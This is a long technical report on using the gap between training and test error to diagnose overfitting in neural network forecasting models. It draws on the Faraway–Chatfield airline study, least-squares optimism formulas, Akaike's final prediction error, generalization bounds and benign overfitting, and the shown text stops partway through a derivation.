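# Training error and test error as a check for overfitting in neural forecasting models

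## What training error, test error and overfitting mean in forecasting

Training error is a forecasting model's average error on the data used to set its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Test error is its average error on later data not used in the fitting. People who train neural networks to forecast time series, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly sales, compare the two to check for overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. A network with enough weights can reproduce its training data closely whether or not it has found a pattern that will still hold next month, so a low training error alone is weak evidence that it will forecast well.

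Textbooks usually teach the comparison of training and test error on data with no time order, such as photographs or patient records. Time series are ordered, which affects how forecasters build the training and test sets and what a difference between the two errors can mean.

### From a series to windows

A network learns from examples, each with an input and a correct answer, and in the simplest case one series has to supply all of them. Take ten monthly values:

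12, 15, 14, 18, 20, 19, 23, 25, 24, 28

Suppose the model forecasts each value from the three before it. Forecasters call these earlier values lags, where lag 1 is one step back and lag 2 is two steps back. Moving along the series one step at a time gives seven windows, each with three inputs and one target. The first three values can't be targets because fewer than three values come before them.

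| Window | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 18 | training |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 18 | 20 | training |
| 3 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 19 | training |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 23 | training |
| 5 | 20 | 19 | 23 | 25 | validation |
| 6 | 19 | 23 | 25 | 24 | test |
| 7 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 28 | test |

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls such a table an embedded matrix. It calls the last known point the forecast origin and the number of steps forecast beyond it the horizon, which is one here. Real windows are often much longer. *Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (Incardona, Costa and colleagues, 2026) forecasts sensor readings from the motors of a telescope in Sicily, and its best network takes 300 one-minute samples as input and returns the next 300. A local model learns only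 from the windows of one series, while a global model learns from the windows of many series.

The last column of the table divides the windows by date. The forecaster fits the weights on the training windows, uses the validation window to choose settings such as the number of lags or when to stop training, and uses the test windows only to judge the finished model. This order matches real use, in which a forecaster predicts future values from past ones. Window 6 has the validation target, 25, among its inputs, which is legitimate because anyone forecasting the ninth month would already know the eighth month's value. This split gives one test period; rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from several successive origins.

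Joy and colleagues (2025), in *KAN vs LSTM Performance in Time Series Forecasting*, compared two kinds of network on stock prices. Instead of keeping their windows in time order, they shuffled them at random before splitting them 80/20 into training and test parts. In the small table above, a shuffle could put window 5 in the training part and window 4 in the test part. The model would then be tested on predicting the value 23 after training on an input that contained it.

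### Two error measures and the gap

Most networks for forecasting train on mean squared error (MSE). For $N$ windows and a horizon of $H$ steps, with $y$ the actual value and $\hat{y}$ the forecast,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(y_{i,h}-\hat{y}_{i,h}\right)^2 .$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) uses the absolute size of each error instead of its square, so it gives large errors far less weight than MSE does. Both measures reduce a forecast's errors to one number, which can hide how the forecast is wrong. *Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting* (Kudrat, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows three forecasts with similar MSE, of which one follows the wrong pattern, one fluctuates by the wrong amount and one sits at the wrong level.

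The gap is test error minus training error, both in the same measure. On the ten-point series, the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, misses by 4, 2, −1 and 4 on the four training windows, for an MSE of 9.25 and an MAE of 2.75. On the two test windows it misses by −1 and 4, for an MSE of 8.5 and an MAE of 2.5. The gap in MSE is −0.75, a reversed gap, meaning that training error is the larger of the two. The naive forecast has no weights to fit, so it cannot have overfitted or underfitted in the usual sense, and the sign of its gap depends only on which months fell into the training and test parts.

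Test error is an estimate of the model's expected error over all the new data that the same process could produce, which is what a forecaster wants to know. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter "Generalization", explains that the test data had no influence on the weights, so the model's average error on them is an ordinary estimate of a mean, with the usual sampling noise. Training error is a biased estimate because the fitting procedure chose the weights to make it small. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that theorists define the generalization gap using the expected error, and that treating test minus training error as the same thing can obscure noise in the test set, repeated use of the test set and shifts in the data.

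### Overfitting is a comparison between models

The textbook definition of overfitting needs two models. In the version in lecture notes by Riddle (1999), model A overfits the training data if some alternative model B exists such that

$$E_{\text{train}}(A) < E_{\text{train}}(B) \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{new}}(A) > E_{\text{new}}(B),$$

where $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error over the whole distribution of cases. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the same situation: a model fits its sample so closely that its true error exceeds that of another model with a higher training error.

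Nearly every fitted model is overfitted if this definition is taken literally. Fitting picks the weights that do best on one finite sample, and some slightly different weights will almost always do a little worse on that sample and a little better on new data. The definition becomes useful when the alternatives are limited to ones the forecaster could have chosen, such as a network with fewer weights or the same network after less training, and when the difference on new data has to be large enough to matter.

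The gap between training and test error compares one model's performance on two sets of data, whereas overfitting is defined by comparing two models on new data. A large gap is a reasonable sign of overfitting, since a model that has fitted accidents in its training data will do better there than on new data, but a model can have a large gap without overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning notes that among modern networks, the best predictors often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only insofar as it stands in the way of a lower error on new data. If a network has a training error of 1 and a test error of 5, and every available alternative has a test error of 6 or more, switching to an alternative with a smaller gap makes the forecasts worse.

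There is no agreed threshold at which the gap counts as a symptom of overfitting. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, write the gap as validation loss minus training loss (a loss is the error that training minimises) and observe that a small positive difference is normal. They call deciding how large it must be to indicate overfitting "basically a judgment call" and say the literature has no clear guidelines.

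### The usual reading of the two errors

Most people use a simple scheme to interpret training and test error together. *Validation curves*, in the user guide of the popular Python library scikit-learn, covers all four combinations of high and low values. The guide uses scores, where higher is better. In terms of errors, the scheme looks like this.

| Training error | Error on held-out data | Usual reading |
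|---|---|---|
| low | low | the model works |
| high | high | underfitting |
| low | high | overfitting |
| high | low | "usually not possible" |

Errors are "high" or "low" only relative to a baseline, and in forecasting the obvious baseline is the naive forecast. Without it, the second row is misleading. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that on a random walk, a series whose next value is the last value plus pure noise, the naive forecast is the best one theoretically possible. A network trained on such a series will have substantial error on both the training and test parts, even though it has missed no pattern, because the noise can't be predicted.

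The fourth row gets the least thought. Forecasters who have been told that a high training error with a low held-out error is "usually not possible" don't know what to do when they see one, and some call it overfitting because that is the only diagnosis they know. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli found this misconception among their own students, some of whom believed that a validation loss below the training loss means overfitting.

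*Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks* (2025) reports errors for a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a series one step at a time. The training and test errors were very close and the validation error was slightly higher (first row of the table), which the paper presents as evidence of robustness against overfitting. This interpretation is reasonable, but close errors alone cannot rule out that a simpler model would have forecast better.

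The Time Series Modeler app from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, checks for overfitting automatically during training. *Detect Issues When Training Model for Time Series Forecasting*, a MathWorks page for the R2026b release, defines overfitting as a validation loss significantly higher than the training loss. At each validation check, the app compares the validation loss with the average training loss over recent iterations. If the validation loss is more than 10% higher at two or more checks in a row, the app reports overfitting and lists remedies: stronger penalties on large weights, more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), a falling learning rate, fewer hidden units or a smaller network. By default, it also returns the version of the network with the best validation loss, so the user may still get a good model after a warning late in training. A validation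 loss far below the training loss does not trigger the overfitting warning.

### The airline study

*Time series forecasting with neural networks*, a 1998 paper by the statisticians Faraway and Chatfield, gave forecasters a concrete reason to worry about networks that fit too well. Faraway and Chatfield used the monthly number of international airline passengers from January 1949 to December 1960, fitting models to the first 132 months and forecasting the last 12. Their networks had one layer of hidden neurons, the units between inputs and output. They varied the number of these neurons and the lags, meaning which earlier months the networks used as inputs. For comparison, they used the standard Box–Jenkins model for this series, a linear model of the logged data with two parameters.

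They knew the fitting procedure could get stuck. For one small network, different random starting weights led to seven different solutions. So they refitted every network at least 50 times and kept the solution with the smallest training error.

They reported errors as sums of squares, over roughly 120 months for training and 12 for testing. Dividing each sum by its number of months gives the mean squared errors below, in squared thousands of passengers. The first test column shows the error for forecasts made one month ahead, always using the latest actual values. The second shows the error for forecasting all of 1960 from December 1959.

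| Model | Parameters | Training MSE | Test MSE, one month ahead | Gap | Test MSE, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lags 1–4, 2 neurons | 13 | 605 | 858 | 253 | 48,767 |
| Lags 1–13, 4 neurons | 61 | 22 | 933 | 911 | 3,433 |
| Lags 1, 2, 12, 2 neurons | 11 | 181 | 242 | 61 | 283 |
| Lags 1, 2, 12, 4 neurons | 21 | 159 | 858 | 699 | 5,683 |
| Box–Jenkins | 2 | 91 | 358 | 267 | 325 |

The network with 13 lags and four neurons had 61 weights for 119 usable training months, about one weight for every two observations. Its training error was the lowest of any model in the comparison and less than a quarter of the Box–Jenkins model's, but its one-month-ahead test error was more than two and a half times the Box–Jenkins model's. This is overfitting, because a model that fit the training data less closely forecast better. A small increase in size can be enough to cause it. Adding two neurons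 to a network with lags 1, 2 and 12 cut the training error slightly and multiplied the test error by three and a half. Faraway and Chatfield plotted the forecasts of both networks and found that the larger one had curved to fit the middle range of the data, which made its forecasts for high values too low.

Training error was therefore a bad guide to choosing a model, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common correction for it, was not much better. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to a measure of fit, and the 61-weight network had the lowest AIC. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each parameter more, led to a network with six weights and sensible forecasts, but the Box–Jenkins model had an even better BIC. Faraway and Chatfield concluded that it was unwise to apply neural networks "blindly in 'black box' mode", despite promises at the time that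 people with little knowledge of forecasting could use them. The networks that did well had lags 1 and 12, and sometimes 13, among their inputs, and choosing these relied on knowing how seasonal series behave.

The evidence is narrow because it comes mainly from one short series with a twelve-month test. Several small networks forecast those twelve months about as well as the Box–Jenkins model, or better, but none matched it when Faraway and Chatfield lengthened the test to 18 months. They concluded that two series gave little insight into the general forecasting ability of networks. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, still cited the study as an example of networks that fitted well and forecast poorly. They noted that standard methods had also beaten autoregressive networks in NN3, a forecasting competition meant to showcase neural methods. However,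 *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reports that transformers, a newer network design, outperform established methods on electricity load.

The table also shows that the gap between training and test error can be misleading. The network with lags 1 to 4 underfits. It has no input from the same month a year earlier, so it cannot follow the seasons properly, and both its errors are high. Yet its gap of 253 is almost the same as the gap of 267 for the Box–Jenkins model, whose test error is less than half as large. A rule that flagged any test error more than 10% above training error would flag all five models here, along with every other network in Faraway and Chatfield's main comparison. They regarded test error above training error as common in forecasting. Their reasons included that an analyst who picks the best of many fitted models will be too optimistic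 about it, and that the process behind the series may change.

### Same task, equal difficulty

The usual reading of a gap between training and test error assumes that both errors measure the same task on equally difficult data. Whether the task is the same can be checked from how each error was computed. In the airline study, the training errors are one-month-ahead errors, so subtracting them from the whole-year test errors would mix the effect of a longer horizon with the effect of new data. For the network with lags 1 to 4, nearly all of the difference would come from the horizon.

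Dive into Deep Learning assumes that training and test data are independent draws from identical distributions, and says that without this assumption, or a milder substitute, we can conclude nothing about generalization. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list the same condition before defining overfitting. Windows from a time series are not independent, because neighbouring windows share most of their values. A time-ordered split may also break the identical-distribution condition, because the training and test data come from different periods. The two periods are equally hard to forecast on average only if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

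The airline series is not stationary, because traffic grew throughout and the seasonal swings grew with it. A forecast that always misses by 5% misses by about 5 thousand passengers in the lowest month, which had 104 thousand, and by about 31 thousand in the highest, which had 622 thousand. The squared error is about 36 times as large in the highest month. Such a forecast has a large positive gap between test and training error on this series without overfitting. If traffic had shrunk over the same years, the same 5% error would have produced a negative gap.

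## How large a gap theory predicts for a sound model

Even a model of exactly the right form should do slightly better on its training data than on new data that are equally hard to forecast. Fitting adjusts the weights partly to noise in the training targets, which lowers the training error and raises the test error. For a linear model fitted by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the training MSE, a short derivation gives the size of this effect.

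### The expected gap for least squares

Take $n$ windows and a linear model with $p$ weights. Suppose each target equals a weighted sum of its window's inputs plus noise, and that the noise values are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Picture the $n$ noise values as one arrow $\varepsilon$ in a space with $n$ dimensions, one per window. Changing the $p$ weights can move the fitted values in only $p$ directions of that space. Least squares absorbs the part of the noise that lies along those directions, written $P\varepsilon$, and leaves the rest as training errors. Independent noise has an expected squared length of $s^2$ in every direction, so

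$$\text{expected training error} = \frac{1}{n}\,E\lVert \varepsilon - P\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{(n-p)\,s^2}{n} = s^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right).$$

Now keep the same inputs and draw fresh noise $\varepsilon^*$ for the targets. The absorbed noise is still in the model's forecasts, where it is simply a mistake, and the fresh noise adds to it:

$$\text{expected error on fresh noise} = \frac{1}{n}\,E\lVert \varepsilon^* - P\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{(n+p)\,s^2}{n} = s^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right).$$

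The expected gap is $2s^2p/n$. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives the same result and extends it to smooth nonlinear models with many more observations than parameters. It also credits the statistician Bradley Efron with the usual name for the gap, "optimism".

With 200 windows, 20 weights and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.9 and the expected error on fresh noise is 1.1, a gap of 0.2. The test error is 22% above the training error, which exceeds the 10% margin in the MathWorks app's overfitting check, even though the model is as good as a 20-weight model fitted to 200 windows can be. By the formula, a sound linear model with fewer than 21 windows per weight exceeds that margin on average.

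Forecasters test on new inputs as well as new noise. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) separates the error at the training inputs with new noise from the error at new inputs, and notes that the two are usually close when the model is smooth and has few inputs relative to the data. For normally distributed inputs, the error at new inputs is $s^2(1+p/(n-p-1))$, which is 1.11 in the example, compared with 1.10 at the training inputs. With 100 weights and the same 200 windows, it is 2.01, compared with 1.5.

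### A training error below the noise level

Because of this effect, a sound model's training error can be lower than the noise in the data. In *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition*, Meacci, Farina and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict the weight of rapeseed batches soaking in water. They weighed three batches at each of 64 combinations of time and water temperature. Individual weighings scattered around the mean of their three batches with a standard deviation of 0.13 g. The lowest root-mean-square error that can be expected on unseen weighings is therefore 0.13 g, the error of a model that predicts the true mean weight at every point.

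The minimum expected error is lower for the training weighings, because each one helped to determine the measured mean. A mean is a least-squares model with one weight, so the formula applies with $p=1$ and $n=3$. On average, the squared deviations of three weighings from their mean are two thirds of the noise variance, so a model that reproduced the measured means perfectly would have a training error of $\sqrt{2/3} \times 0.13 = 0.106$ g. The networks had a training error of 0.128 g and a test error of 0.142 g when the researchers held out 38 of the 192 weighings at random. Meacci and colleagues conclude that a training error below 0.13 g is not a sign of overfitting. A training error of 0.106 g would be less reassuring, since the model would have fitted the noise in the means.

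The same study provides a check of the formula. The researchers held out one batch and predicted it using only the mean of the other two, so $p=1$ and $n=2$. The formula then gives a training MSE of half the noise variance and a test MSE of one and a half times the noise variance, a ratio of 3. The measured root-mean-square errors were 0.094 g in training and 0.162 g in testing, and the ratio of their squares is 2.97.

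### Akaike's final prediction error

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned the same reasoning into a tool for forecasting. Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, wanted to choose the order of an autoregression, a linear model that forecasts a series from its own last $M$ values. He defined the final prediction error (FPE) as the expected squared one-step error when the fitted model forecasts a separate, independent series from the same process. For a series of length $N$ and a model with $M$ lags and an estimated mean, so $M+1$ fitted numbers, his estimate is

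$$\text{FPE} = \left(1+\frac{M+1}{N}\right)\frac{N}{N-M-1}\,R_M = \frac{N+M+1}{N-M-1}\,R_M,$$

where $R_M$ is the training MSE. The factor $N/(N-M-1)$ undoes the optimism of the training error to recover the noise variance, and the other factor adds the cost of estimating the weights. With $N=200$ and $M=19$, the whole correction is 220/180, which turns the training error of 0.9 into 1.1.

Akaike computed the final prediction error (FPE) for every number of lags up to a limit and picked the number with the lowest FPE. On three real series of 511, 511 and 524 points, with a limit of 44 lags, the procedure chose 15, 13 and 5 lags. The 15-lag model has 16 fitted parameters, and its FPE is 6% above its training error. A gap of that size between training and test error would give a forecaster no reason to suspect a fault.

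Akaike's definition uses a separate series, whereas forecasters predict the future of the series they trained on. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* proves for autoregressions that, as the series grows, the order that FPE or the related AIC picks ends up predicting the same series' next value no worse than the best candidate order.

The formulas are most accurate when the order is small relative to the length of the series. Broersen (2000), in *Finite Sample Criteria for Autoregressive Order Selection*, reports that actual averages depart noticeably from the large-sample formulas once the order exceeds about a tenth of the number of observations. Above that order, the results also depend on which algorithm fits the weights. In Broersen's simulations of 10,000 series of 100 points, the variance of the log training error more than doubled at high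 orders for most algorithms. In a single series, a model with many lags can therefore have a training error far below its expected value by chance, and a correction based on averages will then favour that model.

### Why counting weights fails for neural networks

A network's weight count should not be used as $p$ in the formula. The formula requires every weight to absorb one unit of noise, which is true of least squares with linearly independent inputs but not of fitting procedures in general. With 100,000 weights and 10,000 windows, for example, $p/n$ would be 10 and the expected training error would be negative, which is impossible.

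The general version measures absorption directly. Patil and colleagues define a fitted model's degrees of freedom as

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\left(y_i,\hat{y}_i\right),$$

which adds up how strongly each target pulls its own fitted value towards itself. Efron's optimism theorem then puts the expected gap at the training inputs at $2s^2\,\text{df}/n$ for any fitting procedure. Least squares has exactly $p$ degrees of freedom. A network usually has far fewer than its weights, because training does not use all its freedom to follow individual targets. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) estimated roughly one degree of freedom per 100 weights in networks trained on synthetic data, and fewer in deeper networks than in shallow ones with the same number of weights. At that rate, the network with 100,000 weights would have about 1,000 degrees of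 freedom, and its expected gap would again be 20% of the noise variance. The rate is a rough average from small networks, so it is no substitute for measuring.

The seed networks had 44 parameters and were trained on about 154 weighings. If all 44 parameters counted, theory would predict a training error of about 0.11 g and a test error of about 0.15 g. The observed errors of 0.128 g and 0.142 g are closer together, so the networks fitted less noise than the parameter count implies.

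Counting weights can also predict too small a gap. In the airline study, Akaike's correction for the network with 61 weights and 119 usable months is a factor of 3.1, but the network's one-month-ahead test error was 42 times its training error. Some of the excess has nothing to do with fitting, since the Box–Jenkins model, with only two parameters and a correction of about 3%, had a test error almost four times its training error. The network's excess is much larger, and part of it may come from repeated refitting in search of the lowest training error, which fits extra noise that a count of weights doesn't account for.

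Researchers have proposed better measures of complexity than the number of weights. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) computes an effective dimensionality from how sharply the training loss curves around the fitted weights, and reports that it tracked the test loss of wide image networks much better than the number of weights did. Patil and colleagues use the error at new inputs to redefine a model's degrees of freedom as the number of weights a least-squares model would need to have the same optimism. In their example with 100 observations and up to 300 inputs, the model that predicted best had more inputs than observations but fairly few degrees of freedom by this measure. However, their method requires an estimate of the prediction error, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict the gap in advance.

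### How often chance reverses the gap

The formulas give the average gap, and the gap in a single test period can be far from it. If the one-step test errors of the earlier model with 200 windows, 20 weights and a noise variance of 1 are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.1, the average of 24 squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is larger than the expected gap of 0.2.

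The exact chance of a reversed gap comes from the F distribution, the standard distribution for the ratio of two independent variance estimates. Divide the test error by its expected value, 1.1, and the training error by its expected value, 0.9. The ratio of the results follows an F distribution with 24 and 180 degrees of freedom, for the 24 test errors and the 200 windows minus 20 weights. The gap reverses when that ratio falls below 0.9/1.1, or 0.818, which happens 29% of the time. With 240 test points it happens 7% of the time. The same calculation for a smaller and a larger model gives:

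| Weights | Expected training error | Expected test error | Chance of a reversed gap, 24 test points | Chance of a reversed gap, 240 test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 29% | 7% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 12% | 0.2% |

Reversed gaps are most common for the smallest model, which has fitted the least noise, so a small reversed gap on a short test period fits well with a model that is not overfitted. Even with unlimited test data, the model with 20 weights has a 2% chance of a reversed gap, because its training error is itself a noisy average over 200 windows. With 24 test points, this sound model also has a test error more than twice its training error about 4% of the time, purely by chance.

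Multi-step forecasts make the averages noisier. On a random walk, the error of a 12-step forecast is the sum of the next 12 random shocks. The 12-step forecast made one step later shares 11 of those shocks, so its error is nearly the same. As a result, the average squared error of forecasts from 240 successive origins is about as variable as that of 30 independent forecasts. If the expected errors stay at 0.9 and 1.1, this overlap in the test errors alone raises the chance of a reversed gap from 7% to about 26%. If the model is also trained on 12-step targets, its training errors overlap too, and the chance rises to about 30%.

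The same luck can make one model seem better than another, for example when a network appears to beat the naive forecast on a random walk. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a large enough dataset should show that such a result is spurious.

### Bounds for local and global models

Calculating the expected gap requires the noise variance and the number of degrees of freedom. Generalization bounds require less information and give a worst-case limit, which holds with high probability, on how far the expected error on new data exceeds the training error. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) uses a simple bound to compare local and global models.

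They assume that the error measure lies between 0 and 1, after rescaling if necessary, and that the model can pick from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible forecasting functions. For one function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its average error over $N$ independent examples is likely to stray from its expected error. Fitting picks a function after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all the candidates at once, and the chance of failure grows by a factor of up to $|\mathcal{H}|$. Solving for the distance gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

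$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the training error and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on new data.

For $K$ independent series with $N$ examples each, the denominator becomes $2NK$. A global model picks one function for all the series, so its complexity term stays at $\log|\mathcal{J}|$, where $\mathcal{J}$ is its set of functions. Local models pick a separate function for each series, so if each series has three candidate functions, there are $3^K$ possible combinations. The complexity term for local models is the sum of $\log|\mathcal{H}_i|$ over all the series, where $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the set of candidate functions for series $i$.

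If there are 1,000 series with 100 examples each, and each weight counts as a 64-bit number, as in Montero-Manso and Hyndman, then local models with three weights per series have 3,000 weights in total. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound allows their expected error to exceed their training error by up to 0.82. For a single global model with 100 weights, it allows a gap of up to 0.15. A global model's bound becomes as loose as the local models' only when it has 3,000 weights, which is why Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend global models that are more complex than any one local model. Their experiments support this, though the global models often didn't need the extra complexity. Global linear models were competitive with far fewer total weights than the simplest local methods.

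The bounds are too loose to predict an actual gap. In the least-squares example with 20 weights and 200 windows, the bound allows a gap of about 1.5, but the error cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use bounds only to compare approaches, and they call preferring the approach with the tighter bound a heuristic that does not guarantee a lower error.

A small gap implies only that the test error will be close to the training error, which may be high. For example, a forecaster who fixed an arbitrary constant as the forecast before seeing any data would have only one candidate function. This would give the tightest possible bound, and an expected gap of zero if the training and test data were equally difficult, but the forecasts would be bad. Global models can have a milder form of this weakness because one function has to forecast every series. Fitting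 each series separately, with the same set of candidate functions, always gives a training error at least as low.

### What changes when the data are dependent

The expected-gap formula can still hold when neighbouring windows overlap, because its derivation requires independent noise but not independent inputs. A correct one-step model has independent errors even when its inputs overlap heavily, which is why Akaike's correction works for autoregressions.

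The formula fails when noise is correlated, as it is in multi-step forecasts. Slowly varying inputs can follow slowly varying noise, so $p$ weights can absorb more than $p$ units of noise. The training error then falls further, and the expected gap on independent data widens. The wider gap makes chance reversals less common, but the extra variability from correlated noise makes them more common, so the net effect depends on the series.

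*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) analyzes the effect of correlated data on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Generalized cross-validation, the usual way to estimate ridge regression's test error without test data, multiplies the training error by a correction factor, much as Akaike's formula does. In the paper's simulations with strongly correlated data, some existing versions of this correction underestimated the test error and others overestimated it. The paper derives a version that works if the noise has the same correlation over time as the inputs. When the two correlations differ, no fixed multiple of the training error gives the test error.

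They also studied test points soon after the training data. These points resemble the last training points, so their error is lower, at roughly $1-\rho$ times the long-run error, where $\rho$ is the share of the test input's variance that the training inputs can predict. If the correlation between time points decays by about 1% per step, $\rho$ is about 0.9 five steps after the training data end, and the expected error is about a tenth of the long-run error. A short test period right after training can therefore make the gap small or negative for a model that will do much worse later.

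Some bounds for neural networks allow for dependence, provided it fades with time. Kurisu, Fukami and Koike (2022), in *Adaptive Deep Learning for Nonlinear Time Series Models*, assume exponential β-mixing, which means that dependence between the past and the future weakens exponentially with the time between them. The series need not be stationary. Their bounds apply to the error on an independent copy of the series. If the distribution of the series stays the same, forecasting $s$ steps beyond the training data increases this error by at most a term that shrinks as $s$ grows. Random walks do not seem to be exponentially β-mixing, although Kurisu and colleagues know of no formal proof. Montero-Manso and Hyndman handle dependence more simply, by treating $N$ in their bounds as an effective sample size that is smaller than the length of the series but grows with it.

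### Networks that fit noisy data exactly

Large networks can drive the training error to zero on noisy data. Each fitted value then equals its target, so the degrees of freedom equal $n$ and the expected error on new targets at the training inputs is $2s^2$, regardless of what the model predicts at other inputs. Patil and colleagues show that the error at new inputs can be much lower. For some models that fit every training target exactly, it approaches the noise variance $s^2$, the lowest possible error, as the data grow. With a noise variance of 1, such a model would have a training error of 0 and a test error near 1.0, so the gap would also be near 1.0. That is about five times the gap of the 20-weight least-squares model, though the forecasts would be better.

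Theorists call this benign overfitting, although a model that no simpler one beats is not overfitted by this report's definition. Mallinar and colleagues proposed two further categories in 2022. In tempered overfitting, the error settles at a constant above the minimum. A simple example is a forecast that copies the target of the most similar past window. Its error includes the noise in the copied target as well as the new noise, so it stays near $2s^2$ however long the history. In catastrophic overfitting, the predictions become very inaccurate. Training error cannot distinguish between the three categories because it is zero in all of them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes the point that, in classification, every exact fit stores all the noise in its training labels, and benign and tempered cases differ in how much of that noise affects predictions at new inputs.

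Exact fitting is harmless when the absorbed noise hardly affects predictions on new data. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains how this happens in linear regression with more weights than observations. The fit must change to match each noisy target, but it can do so mostly along combinations of inputs that contribute little to the average prediction error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that such results cannot contradict classical learning theory, because that theory consists of theorems. The bounds in the previous sections are upper limits, so test error can be low even when a bound is too loose to be informative. Adding weights can also lower the test error again after it has risen, a pattern called double descent.

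The favourable cases need special conditions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies the smoothest functions that pass through every noisy training point when the number of input variables is fixed. Smoothness forces such a function to be wrong in a small neighbourhood around each noisy point. As data accumulate, these neighbourhoods shrink but become more numerous, and together they keep the expected error above the minimum by a constant amount. The paper's review of earlier work describes two-layer networks that showed benign overfitting only when the number of input variables exceeded roughly the square of the number of examples, and tempered overfitting with one input variable. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives an error bound for deep networks that fit partly corrupted targets, and the bound has a floor that rises with the share of corrupted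 targets.

Forecasting networks often have many more windows than inputs per window, which is closer to the unfavourable setting. The most direct result on time series is for linear models with far more inputs than observations. Nakakita and Imaizumi (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization*, proved that exact fitting can still be harmless in such models when the inputs and the noise are correlated over time. If the correlation dies out quickly, the excess error shrinks as fast as it would with independent data. If the correlation persists, the excess error can still go to zero, but more slowly. Their proofs assume that the inputs are independent of the noise. A model that forecasts a series from its own past values violates this assumption, because the noise in one month's value becomes part of the next month's input.

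## What controlled training experiments show

The formulas for the expected gap describe a model after fitting. A neural network fits its data gradually, so researchers can record both errors as it trains and look for the point where further training starts to make forecasts worse. Experiments that vary the length of training, the size of the network or the amount of noise give the most direct evidence of whether a widening gap marks that point.

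### Networks trained on noise and on a noisy sine

Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté (2019), in *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting*, trained fully connected networks on series whose structure they knew. The first series was 100 draws of pure noise with mean zero, which a network with one hidden layer of 500 units could fit almost perfectly. All of that fit was overfitting, because the best forecast of new draws is always zero.

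The second series was a sine wave with added noise, $y_i = \sin(0.1\,t_i) + c\,\varepsilon_i$, with $t$ running from 0 to 100 and $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network forecast each value from the five before it. With $c=0.1$, networks that trained for 100,000 iterations (single updates of the weights) reached a lower training error than networks that trained for 10,000, and a higher test error. With the noise raised to $c=0.3$, Borovykh and colleagues compared 1,000 iterations with 10,000:

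| Hidden layers | Iterations | Test error | Trace of input Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.43 | 29.1 |

If these test errors are MSEs on noisy targets, they can be compared with the expected MSEs of simple forecasts. Repeating the last value would have an expected MSE of about 0.185 on this series, with 0.18 from the noise in the last value and the target and 0.005 from the movement of the sine. The best linear forecast from five such values would average about 0.13. Both networks were therefore about as accurate as the best linear forecast after 1,000 iterations, but much worse than repeating the last value after 10,000. Depth made little difference after 1,000 iterations, but the extra training raised the ten-layer network's test error more.

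### A sign of overfitting computed from the training data

The last column of the table measures how sharply the loss curves as the inputs change. It gives the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the input Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to a window's input values. Borovykh and colleagues average the trace over the training windows, so the measure needs no held-out data.

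Its link to the gap comes from a short expansion. Suppose a test window has the same inputs as a training window plus fresh noise $\alpha\varepsilon$, with independent standard normal values in $\varepsilon$. Expand the loss $L$ around the training inputs $x$ to second order and average over the noise. The first-order term averages to zero, and so do the products of different noise values, which leaves

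$$E\left[L(x+\alpha\varepsilon)-L(x)\right] \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H^x),$$

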